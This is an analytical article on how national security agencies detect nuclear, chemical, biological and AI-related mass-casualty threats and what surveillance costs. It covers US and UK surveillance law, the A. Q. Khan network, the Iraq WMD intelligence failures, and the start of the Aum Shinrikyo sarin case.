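# National security agencies and mass-casualty technologies: what they can detect, and what the surveillance costs

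## Agencies, mass-casualty weapons and the law of surveillance

A national security agency is a state body that collects intelligence or protects the state against threats. The best known in the United States are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI); in the United Kingdom they are MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Part of their work concerns mass-casualty technologies, which let a state or a small group kill thousands of people or more. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are the established examples. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be another, to the extent that it could help people build or use such weapons. Since 2026, some agencies have also assessed privately built AI models.

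Officials use the term "counterproliferation" for the effort to detect, slow or stop the spread of mass-casualty weapons. This effort depends on information about people and companies, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

Police usually investigate crimes after they happen. This mostly works for burglary, because the loss is limited and a conviction may deter the next burglar. It is inadequate for a nuclear explosion or the release of a contagious pathogen, where one failure can be irreversible. Governments therefore ask agencies to act before anyone has completed an offence, and legislatures have criminalised earlier steps. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to prepare for an act of terrorism in any way. US law punishes the possession of a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies.

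To act early, an agency must rely on hints such as a purchase, a trip or an unusual question to a supplier. Most of the goods and skills involved are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and weapons uses, so these hints often lead to the wrong person. An innocent person, firm or programme that an agency flags as a threat is a false positive. Real weapon-makers are very rare, so a broad search will flag mostly innocent people unless the hint is highly specific. How specific a hint can be depends greatly on the technology.

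### How visible each technology is

Nuclear programmes are the hardest to hide. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large plant, years of work and specialised equipment that few firms sell. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and customs officers can notice the equipment orders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one device, and a car could carry either amount. A group that stole or bought the material could skip nearly all of the visible steps.

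Making chemical weapons requires precursors (the ingredients of the finished agent) in bulk and somewhere to process them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the most worrying chemicals and obliges member states to declare plants that handle them above set quantities. But industry uses many of the same chemicals to make pesticides, flame retardants and plastics, so a large order proves little by itself, and an investigator has to find out why the buyer wants the chemicals.

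Biological weapons projects leave the fewest signs for agencies to detect. Microbes multiply, so the starting sample can be tiny, and a project needs little that a normal laboratory lacks. Skill is probably the main barrier, but it cannot be tracked through customs records. From outside, a project to make a pathogen more dangerous can look much like a project to make a vaccine against it.

A frontier AI model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) is easier to detect during training than afterwards. Training is conspicuous because it takes a large computing cluster, with thousands of specialised chips and a heavy supply of electricity. The finished model is a file of numbers, which anyone who obtains it can copy for almost nothing and run on far less hardware than the training took. An agency that missed the training will therefore have few later chances to notice anything.

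This ordering affects privacy because an agency can watch a key material that is rare, but if everything needed for a weapon is common, the agency has little left to watch except people.

### Who does what

| Task | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence, largely from human sources | CIA | MI6 |
| Signals intelligence | NSA | GCHQ |
| Domestic security | FBI | MI5 |
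| Police investigation and arrest | FBI, state and local police | Counter Terrorism Policing, local forces |
| Weapons laboratories | Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia | Atomic Weapons Establishment; Porton Down |

Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and electronic signals. The weapons laboratories supply expertise that spies and police officers lack, such as how to tell whether a machine part or a soil sample is evidence of a weapon.

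The two countries differ most in the middle of the table. MI5 officers cannot arrest anyone and must hand a case to the police. In the United States, the FBI does both jobs. In its budget request to Congress, the FBI (2026) calls itself the lead domestic intelligence and law enforcement agency, citing Executive Order 12333, which divides up American intelligence work. Combining the two roles removes a handover at which a warning can get lost, but it also gives an organisation that gathers intelligence on people who may be harmless the power to arrest them.

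International inspectors, unlike national agencies, go only where states have agreed to let them go. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so detecting biological weapons, the least visible of the three, is left to national agencies.

### What remains of three US offices in 2026

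The US government created three offices after 2001 to coordinate this work. As of October 2026, none still exists in its original form.

The first was the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence organisations. Under the U.S. Code (*National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center*), its task was to prevent and halt the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, from 2022, to lead intelligence work on foreign biological threats. In August 2025 ODNI declared the Center redundant, saying that National Intelligence Council staff already monitored intelligence on proliferation. ODNI estimated the saving at about $29 million a year and added that global health was well outside its own core mission.

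U.S. Congress (2025) then ordered the Director of National Intelligence to terminate the Center within 180 days of 18 December 2025, or by mid-June 2026. Intelligence Online's *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* (2026) reported in April that the Center was in its last weeks, but there is no public confirmation that it closed on schedule. The Director must appoint an official to oversee the Center's duties and must still lead the integration of intelligence on biological threats. The new wording is weaker on weapons, as it now requires the Director to "support efforts to" prevent and halt their spread. Intelligence Online also reported that the agencies had begun reorganising to strengthen their coverage of biological threats, partly to keep up with China's progress in biotechnology, so ending the Center does not mean they have lost interest in the subject.

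The FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate seems to have lost its separate place at headquarters. ScienceBlog's *Identifying the Vulnerabilities* (2016) dates the directorate's creation to 26 July 2006 and describes a unit under its own assistant director, whose specialists imagined worst-case attacks and tested how emergency services coped with them. By March 2026, the FBI listed no such directorate, only a Weapons of Mass Destruction Program within its Counterterrorism Division. The program's mission is to lead domestic intelligence and law enforcement efforts against such threats, much as one would expect the directorate's to have been.

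The third office, Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), bought detectors and trained local responders. According to DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics*, in that year its BioWatch programme sampled for airborne pathogens around the clock in 32 metropolitan areas, and its Securing the Cities programme helped more than 675 partners in 14 urban areas look for nuclear and radiological material. The appropriations act of April 2026 broke the office up. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* traces where each piece went:

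- The Federal Emergency Management Agency received about $217 million, including training, Securing the Cities and an $84 million biological support programme.
- The Secretary's own office took over risk analysis and the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, with $57 million.
- The department's Science and Technology Directorate received $54 million for research and its support.
- Customs and Border Protection got some $42 million, mostly for large radiation detectors. Three other agencies shared $4 million for portable ones.

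These sums total roughly $374 million, compared with $409 million for the whole office in fiscal 2025, so most of the money survived. It may move again, because the administration's fiscal 2027 request would put the strategy, intelligence and biosurveillance work in a new office within the department's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reported in September that the Science and Technology Directorate wanted new test sites, industry partnerships and dedicated staff for biosurveillance.

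The Office of Senator Gary Peters' *Peters Report Finds Trump Administration Has Dismantled Critical Counterterrorism Infrastructure* lists preparedness for weapons of mass destruction among the programmes that the administration weakened or dismantled, and counts more than 1,300 staff removed from the DHS components that deal with terrorism. Peters is the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee. His figure covers all counterterrorism work, so it is weak evidence of cuts to weapons detection. The budget lines do support a narrower concern, that nobody below the Secretary is answerable for a mission spread over seven parts of the department. This matters because the pieces of a weapons plot tend to turn up in different places.

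### Foreign and domestic surveillance

Agencies gather communications in two main ways. Targeted collection takes the communications of chosen people, accounts or devices. Bulk collection takes data on a whole population or class of people, for analysts to search later. Either can also pick up communications from people who are not targets but were in contact with one, which is called incidental collection.

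American law starts from the targeted model. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and allows a warrant only if there is "probable cause" and the warrant specifically describes the place to search and the persons or things to seize. In practice, an officer swears to the facts and a judge decides whether to issue the warrant before the search begins. The Supreme Court extended this protection to telephone conversations in *Katz v. United States* (1967).

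The Supreme Court did not decide until 1972 whether the warrant rule also bound the president in matters of national security. In that case, the government had wiretapped, without a warrant, a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan. The Court held unanimously that a purely domestic threat did not exempt the government from the warrant rule, but it expressly declined to rule on the activities of foreign powers. In 1990 it held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's home in Mexico from an American search. Under these cases, Fourth Amendment protection depends on who the target is and where, not on how dangerous the suspected weapon might be.

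British law makes a similar distinction. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister may issue an interception warrant only if the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The Act also permits bulk interception, provided the main aim is to intercept communications with people overseas.

In the United States, the foreign exception had already caused serious trouble. A Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 and found that they had used tools meant for foreign enemies on Americans. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies over almost three decades. The FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation.

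The committee also looked at results. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI opened more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives, people who might in theory try to overthrow the government. In those years prosecutors brought no case under the laws against planning or advocating such an overthrow. Many of the people in the files were civil rights workers and opponents of the Vietnam War. Convictions are a poor measure of prevention, which a defender could say was the purpose, but that argument could be used to excuse any amount of surveillance.

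Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. It set up the FISA Court to rule on wiretaps inside the country. The court sits mostly in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Government lawyers must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses the telephone line or account to be tapped. They must also follow rules that limit what an agency keeps and shares about Americans. The judge does not have to find that anyone has committed a crime. The test is stricter for citizens and permanent residents. It generally requires knowing involvement in something like espionage, sabotage or terrorism, and political speech alone is never enough.

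In 2008, Congress widened the Act's definition of "foreign power" to include foreign groups engaged in the international proliferation of mass-casualty weapons. It also added Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants.

Many cases still don't fit neatly into one category. A smuggling ring may buy from firms in a dozen countries, some of them American. A resident with no foreign ties who grows a pathogen in a garage is outside the Act. To tap that person's phone, the FBI needs an ordinary criminal warrant, which requires evidence of a crime, and that evidence may so far consist of little more than a few legal purchases.

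### Four questions for every case

The cases run from a nuclear smuggling network to the review of AI models, and they differ in almost every detail. Four questions make them comparable:

1. What had to be noticed? This covers the physical or digital signs that existed at the time, leaving out what became obvious only afterwards.
2. Whose information was needed? It might belong to a few suspects, to the customers of one industry, or to everybody with a telephone.
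3. What limited the agency? The law is one candidate. Others are secrecy between agencies, a shortage of expertise, a mistaken theory, and policymakers who preferred to wait.
4. What came of it? The answer includes attacks stopped or missed, and also the false positives and the people whose records the agency searched for nothing.

The public evidence on the fourth question covers failures better than successes. Failures lead to inquiries with published findings, while agencies often keep their successes secret to protect a source. When agencies do announce a success, outsiders can seldom check whether it depended on the surveillance.

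## Nuclear weapons: the Khan network and the mistaken case against Iraq

Between 2002 and 2004, American and British intelligence agencies broke up a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had spent years selling the means to enrich uranium. They were also assessing Iraq, and most American agencies mistakenly judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Purchases of dual-use equipment were central to both cases, and the agencies interpreted them correctly for Khan and Libya but wrongly for Iraq.

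### How Khan got the designs

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium gas very fast inside a thin-walled tube called a rotor. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine raises the share only a little, so engineers link thousands of them in chains called cascades. Developing a reliable design takes years of trial and error.

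Khan skipped most of that work. After studying in Europe, he took a job with a Dutch company that was helping to build an enrichment plant for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium. His job included translating technical documents, which gave him access to designs. In 1976 he took Dutch and German centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where he built an enrichment plant that produced the highly enriched uranium for the country's first nuclear test, in 1998.

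The only warning sign at that stage was that an employee took too much interest in other people's papers, and a colleague reported him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later said that the Dutch authorities came close to arresting Khan in 1975 and again in 1986, but the CIA resisted. The claim appears in Intel Today's *Dr A. Q. Khan* (2016), a blog post, and rests on one politician's memory. If it is true, the CIA was already choosing to watch Khan before he had sold anything.

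### A supply chain of private firms

Khan first used his European contacts to buy equipment for Pakistan. Later he used the same people to sell to other countries. The best public account of them comes from the trial of three Swiss engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, which Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, describe from the courtroom. (Their institute had earlier helped the Swiss prosecutors, so they were not neutral.) They count upwards of 50 key people, spread over several countries:

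- In Switzerland, the Tinners made specialised valves and other parts. Friedrich Tinner had dealt with Khan since the 1970s.
- In Germany and South Africa, Gotthard Lerch and two associates worked on the equipment that feeds gas into a cascade and draws it off again.
- In Malaysia, a company run by B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, made centrifuge components in quantity.
- In Dubai, Tahir arranged shipping and payment.

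Tahir told the Malaysian police that in 1994 or 1995 he had sent two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

Many of the orders were for dual-use goods, such as valves, pumps and precision metal parts, and looked harmless on their own. To detect a weapons programme, an agency had to connect orders in different countries to the same few buyers. This required information about a few dozen people and the factories, banks and shipping companies they used, but not data on whole populations.

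### Watching longer or stopping sooner

In the 1990s British intelligence had only scattered clues that Khan was discussing sales. By early 2000 analysts could see a pattern. That April the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's agreed intelligence assessments, linked Khan to enrichment equipment going to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. By September it noted that the network was expanding to mass-produce parts for large cascades. In July 2002 it judged Khan's network central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons programme.

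George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, wrote in his memoir that the agency gained its own access to the Khan network from the late 1990s through "a series of daring operations over several years", as the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) noted.

The Tinners were among the CIA's sources, but accounts differ on when the agency recruited them. Friedrich Tinner told the court about a $1 million contract, dated 18 June 2003, with a CIA front company called Big Black River Technologies. Press reports had said Urs Tinner began working for the CIA in 2000 or 2001, and Swissinfo reported his claim that he had tipped off American intelligence about Libya's programme. If the earlier date is right, the CIA had a source inside the network for two or three years while he was helping to equip Libya.

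Throughout this period, the British and American governments put off acting against the network because they wanted to find all of its suppliers and customers, and to learn about other countries' nuclear programmes from Khan's sales. An early arrest would probably have warned everyone else involved. But the delay let the deliveries continue, and by 2003 the British government had concluded that it could not safely wait any longer.

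In October 2003 the German-registered ship *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory towards Libya. Intelligence officers had followed the parts through each stage of the supply chain, and German and Italian authorities helped them divert the ship to Italy. British and American officials could now confront Libya with the parts while it was still deciding how much to admit about its weapons. On 19 December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

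The seizure was one of several causes. Muammar Gaddafi had wanted better relations with the West since the late 1990s, largely to attract investment, and the invasion of Iraq probably sped up his decision. Intelligence made a clearer difference after the announcement. Libyan officials tried to hide parts of their programmes from the inspectors but failed, because the British and Americans already knew so much about what Libya had bought.

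In the three and a half years between the April 2000 assessment and the seizure, the network expanded its manufacturing and kept supplying Libya. British officials also feared that Khan would sell warhead designs, and Libya turned out to have one. Iran's two containers had arrived years earlier, so acting in 2000 would not have stopped that delivery. How much North Korea received during the delay is not publicly known.

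Most of the known damage from waiting was therefore in Libya, where Gaddafi chose to undo it. Officials could not have counted on that in 2000, so waiting was a gamble, and it would have looked reckless if a customer had kept the equipment. Designs are also much harder to recover than machines. The network's members had nuclear weapon plans and could copy them without leaving a trace at any port, so some copies may still be in private hands.

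Most members of the network received little or no punishment. Pakistan pardoned Khan after he confessed on television in February 2004, though it kept him under house arrest for several years. Lerch served two years of a five-and-a-half-year sentence. Malaysia held Tahir for four years without charge. Many of the others were never tried.

### The Tinner files

The CIA's role nearly ruined the Swiss prosecution of the Tinners. Swiss authorities began investigating the family in early 2004 and seized their computers and papers. American officials privately vouched for the Tinners and pressed the Swiss to treat them leniently. In July 2006 the Swiss justice ministry learned that the seized material included plans for nuclear weapons.

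On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet used its emergency powers to order the destruction of everything investigators had seized, including material unrelated to weapon design. Albright and Rietz put this at about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives. The cabinet kept the order secret and expected the criminal case to collapse.

When the destruction became public in 2008, Pascal Couchepin, the Swiss president, said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep such plans. He also cited the risk that terrorists might obtain them, Swissinfo reported. Former Bush administration officials told the *New York Times* that the main purpose of the destruction was to hide the family's relationship with the CIA, according to a summary in Physics Today's *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (2008).

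The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel) investigated the decision and found, in *Fall Tinner* (2009), that the cabinet had waited sixteen months after the ministry's discovery before considering what danger the plans posed. At that point nobody had identified a specific threat, and the authorities could still have improved security around the files. The United States had suggested handing the plans to a nuclear-armed state, with continued access for Swiss prosecutors, but the cabinet never discussed the idea. The delegation called the destruction disproportionate.

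The order also failed to eliminate the evidence. In December 2008 federal prosecutors reported that copies had survived in their archive, and GPDel counted 39 folders. The government refused to give them to the investigating magistrate. Police with a court order then raided the offices of the federal criminal police and took a safe holding the key to the documents, according to the German broadcaster DW. The government replied that the judge's order had no effect.

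The two sides eventually agreed on a solution that had been possible from the start. Officials replaced the sensitive passages with filler text, and the prosecutors could use the other copies. TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* dates the final judgments to early 2013, after which officials destroyed nearly all the copies while the IAEA observed.

The Tinners pleaded guilty in September 2012 to knowingly helping Libya's weapons programme, and none of them had to spend more time in prison. The judges disliked the deal but accepted it, partly because so much evidence was gone that a full trial might have failed. They doubted that the family had acted out of principle. They traced 25.6 million Swiss francs to the Tinners, of which 22.5 million had come from Tahir. The family would not say what they had done for the CIA, and the United States gave the court no legal assistance.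 As a result, nobody outside the agencies can say how much the three men contributed to ending the network.

Watching Khan's network intruded on relatively few innocent people. Much of the harm was to the Swiss courts, which had to try serious crimes without some of the evidence.

### What the agencies missed before 1991

The overestimate of Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002 stemmed from an earlier underestimate. In November 1990, American agencies saw no coordinated nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and estimated that it would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enrichment and had been much closer to a weapon than they had thought.

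They had also underestimated its biological weapons. Before the war they believed Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted to making 30,165 litres.

These figures come from the *Case Study* of Iraq that the WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and federal judge Laurence Silberman, prepared for President George W. Bush. The commissioners found that the surprise of 1991 shaped the agencies' thinking for the next decade. Analysts had learned that Iraq was good at hiding things, and they were determined not to be fooled again.

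For most of the 1990s the agencies nevertheless kept to the evidence. In December 2000, two years after UN inspectors left Iraq, they still reported that the country did not seem to have taken major steps to restart its nuclear programme.

### The October 2002 estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint view of the American intelligence agencies, and an agency that disagrees can record its dissent. The October 2002 estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, stated with moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb within the decade. It stated with high confidence that Iraq already had biological and chemical weapons.

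After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team set up to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had destroyed its biological weapons at around the same time.

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on a purchase of metal tubes, and the biological one on an informant whom the CIA had never questioned.

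### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, American agencies received a report that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. The New York Times reported that the initial plan was to buy 60,000 from Hong Kong. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) put the total Iraq sought at more than 100,000. Foreign authorities seized a shipment, so analysts had samples to examine. UN rules barred Iraq from importing such tubes because they might have nuclear uses, so the order was illicit whatever its purpose.

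The CIA soon concluded that the tubes were centrifuge rotors. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought that they were probably casings for an Iraqi artillery rocket, the 81-millimetre Nasser. Nearly all of the facts needed to settle the matter were available before the estimate:

| Feature | Argument for centrifuges | What analysts could have established |
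|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough for rotors | Fourteen other countries used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared the same use in 1996 |
| Dimensions | Similar to some old centrifuge designs | They matched the Nasser rocket exactly, including the wall thickness |
| Precision | Stricter than a rocket needs | Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed still greater precision, and inexperienced engineers often over-specify when they copy a design |
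| Price | Up to $17.50 each, apparently a sign of high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

The number of tubes ordered was also odd. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that the tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make one bomb a year, but it was ordering enough tubes for at least 100,000. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a first bomb had ever run so many machines.

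The error survived partly because the CIA trusted the wrong specialists. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, said the tubes were highly unlikely to be rocket casings. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. In September 2002, a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA rejected the proposal because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

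When Iraqi officials said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story. The analysts treated evidence for rockets as evidence of deception, so it could not count against their theory that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the estimate's view of the tubes. The Department of Energy still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, based on weaker signs such as attempts to buy magnets and, reportedly, uranium from Niger. One of its analysts later admitted to the commission that the department had not wanted to say otherwise before a war.

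The Iraq Survey Group eventually found that the rocket programme best explained the tubes, though some facts were hard to reconcile with this. Shortly before the war, for example, Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets while still trying to import the better ones. The investigators attributed this to bureaucratic muddle and engineers' fear of their superiors, which is plausible but would have been hard for analysts in Washington to guess.

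### Curveball

The biological case began in early 2000, when an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum told German intelligence that Iraq made biological agents in mobile laboratories. The Americans gave him the codename Curveball. The Germans would not let them interview him and said he refused to speak to Americans. They instead sent summaries of their interviews with him to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports by September 2001.

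That service did not vet him. Its officials thought their job was only to pass on his reports, and that analysts should decide whether to believe him. CIA analysts found his account detailed and technically sound, and it fitted what they already suspected. In December 2000 they still wrote that they could not confirm production. By October 2002, the agencies had gone from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it had them.

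There were plenty of reasons for doubt:

- In May 2000 an American official attached to the CIA met Curveball briefly. He had a severe hangover, and he spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said that he spoke none.
- In 2001, satellite images showed a wall across the route that his mobile laboratories supposedly used. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
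- In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.
- That autumn, a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was mentally unstable and might be inventing his story.

CIA officers argued about Curveball's reliability in December 2002, and the analysts won. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* quotes an email in which one official wrote that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning", but there is no evidence that anyone sent a warning. The division chief later said that he had warned Tenet and the CIA's deputy director, but both men denied it. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council without knowing of the doubts.

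The estimate was misleading in citing several sources for the mobile laboratories. Three other informants had supplied only one report each, and the Pentagon had formally labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002. But the Pentagon had not withdrawn his report, so analysts began using it again two months later.

Investigators discredited Curveball's story once they could work in Iraq. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had begun. Travel records showed that he had been abroad in 1998, when he said he had witnessed a fatal accident at a production site. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports two months later, believing he had lied to secure asylum.

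Collecting more communications would have done little to correct either claim. The agencies already had the tubes, the rocket's dimensions and an image of the wall, but they failed to test this evidence or share doubts about it. In the Khan case, British agencies had decided early that everyone working on it would share all information, however sensitive. The CIA, by contrast, did not pass the early reports of Curveball's erratic behaviour to analysts outside the agency.

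### What inspectors could see

UN inspectors had a better record on Iraq after 1991 than many people believed at the time. Before the Gulf War, the IAEA mostly visited sites Iraq chose to declare, so it too missed the secret programme. After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. In the summer of 1991, the IAEA confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted to large programmes.

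Early in 1995, UN weapons inspectors showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. Later that year Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted to making biological weapons, and in 1996 the inspectors supervised the destruction of its main plant.

The Iraq Survey Group found that the threat of inspection had also led Saddam to order the destruction of his biological weapons in 1991, because the inspections were more intrusive than he had expected. Iraq destroyed them in secret and so could not later prove that they were gone. American analysts took the missing stocks as a sign that Iraq was hiding them.

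Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in the autumn of 2002. By March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, had reported no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

The IAEA also discredited the story that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. Documents describing the supposed deal reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the CIA's weapons analysts took months to ask for copies. When the IAEA received the documents, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. They contained misspellings and out-of-date legal references, and one gave the wrong weekday for a meeting.

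Even with the host government's consent, inspectors cannot search an entire country for something small, and their failure to find weapons is open to interpretation. One CIA memorandum cited years of fruitless UN searches for mobile laboratories as proof that Iraq had hidden them well. But inspectors could test theories by handling objects, demanding records and questioning engineers, which analysts in Washington mostly could not do. In Libya, inspectors knew from intelligence what to look for, and the two methods worked well together.

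### What the reviews blamed, and what changed

The US Senate's intelligence committee reported first, in July 2004. It found that conclusions in the 2002 estimate were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports, and it mainly blamed poor analysis (PBS, *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence*, 2004).

A British committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, followed within days with its own report. Stinson (2004) reported in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee found "serious flaws" in the intelligence. Key claims from agents had later proved unreliable, and the government had published a dossier without the necessary caveats. Butler also thought the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" had caused confusion. In *The Review of Intelligence*, his statement on publication, he said the committee had tried to avoid it and name each type of weapon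 instead.

Butler's findings caused less upheaval in Britain than the Senate's did in the United States. An article published by the CIA suggested that one reason may have been his broad remit, under which he examined Iraq alongside successes such as Libya and the Khan network.

The Robb-Silberman commission, which reported in March 2005, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. It accepted that suspecting Iraq had been reasonable, but criticised analysts for coming to presume that Iraq had weapons and wanting proof that it did not. It also blamed the agencies for collecting too little intelligence, failing to check sources and not telling policymakers how little evidence there was.

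The commissioners found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysis. But their mandate did not cover what policymakers did with the intelligence, and the Department of Energy's admission suggests that the approach of war affected at least one agency. In Britain, Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that politicians had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

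The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) made 74 recommendations. Congress had already created a Director of National Intelligence in December 2004 to coordinate the agencies. It had also provided for a counterproliferation centre, which it ordered closed in 2025. From 2007 a directive required American analysts to describe the reliability of their sources and to separate evidence from assumption. Britain appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis, and MI6 strengthened its checks on agents.

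In a smaller change, the Pentagon's human intelligence service now reissues an informant's old reports with a warning attached when it discovers that he has fabricated information. In 2005, however, the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which finished assessments had relied on him.

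## Aum Shinrikyo: a chemical attack that police and intelligence services did not foresee

American agencies misjudged Iraq after studying it for years, whereas hardly any intelligence service was paying attention to Aum Shinrikyo, a private religious group in Japan, when it carried out its sarin attacks. Its members released the nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Japanese police had been receiving complaints about the group since 1989.

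### A religious group with a billion dollars

Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher, founded Aum in 1987 and preached that the world would soon end in a war from which only the faithful would be saved. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff statement from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives a detailed early account in English, dating from seven months after the subway attack. The staff drew on government agencies, former members and outside experts, but they kept some of their sources secret and wrote before most of the trials.

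In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised Aum as a religious corporation, which gave it large tax breaks and let it run profitable businesses with almost no official oversight. Its assets grew from less than 430 million yen (about $4.3 million) to more than 100 billion yen (about $1 billion) by 1995. That year it claimed some 50,000 members worldwide, and its largest branch was in Russia. Aum recruited trained scientists, and in 1993 it began work on chemical weapons. Its New York office tried to obtain high-tech equipment and software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*.

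Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament in 1990, and he won about 1,700 of some 500,000 votes. Japanese experts told the Senate staff that this humiliation permanently turned the group against society, although its members had committed murder before the election.

The Matsumoto attack targeted three judges who were due to rule on 19 July 1994 in a fraud suit that local landowners had brought against Aum. On the night of 27 June, members released sarin close to the judges' lodgings. All three fell ill and the court postponed its verdict. Seven people died and hundreds were injured. The Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack, Aum is a shadow* gives a later toll of eight dead.

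In Tokyo, the group attacked five rush-hour trains heading for the government district. The Senate staff counted twelve dead and 5,500 injured, but the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* gives thirteen dead. Weapons experts told the staff that Aum's mistakes had prevented tens of thousands of deaths. The police had evidence that Asahara and his lieutenants learned of a coming raid on their premises and planned the attack to disrupt it.

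### The warning signs and who had them

Most of Aum's crimes came to light only after the subway attack. These are signs that somebody outside the group had at the time:

| Date | Sign | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Families of recruits complained of kidnapping and assault | Police |
| November 1989 | Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented Aum's critics, vanished with his wife and baby son | Police in the Yokohama area |
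| June 1993 | About 100 people complained of fumes from a building apparently linked to Aum | Residents of Koto ward, Tokyo |
| September 1993 | Two members pleaded guilty to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft | Australian authorities in Perth |
| April 1994 | Asahara claimed in a public sermon that aircraft were spraying his followers with poison gas, and named sarin | Anyone who heard or read it |
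| 27 June 1994 | Sarin killed people in Matsumoto | Police in Nagano prefecture |
| 9 July 1994 | A strong odour spread from around Aum's main compound, and members refused to let police in | Police in Yamanashi prefecture |
| September 1994 | An innkeeper accused the group of robbing him | Police in Miyazaki prefecture |
| November 1994 | Followers broke into an electronics company | Police, who arrested them |
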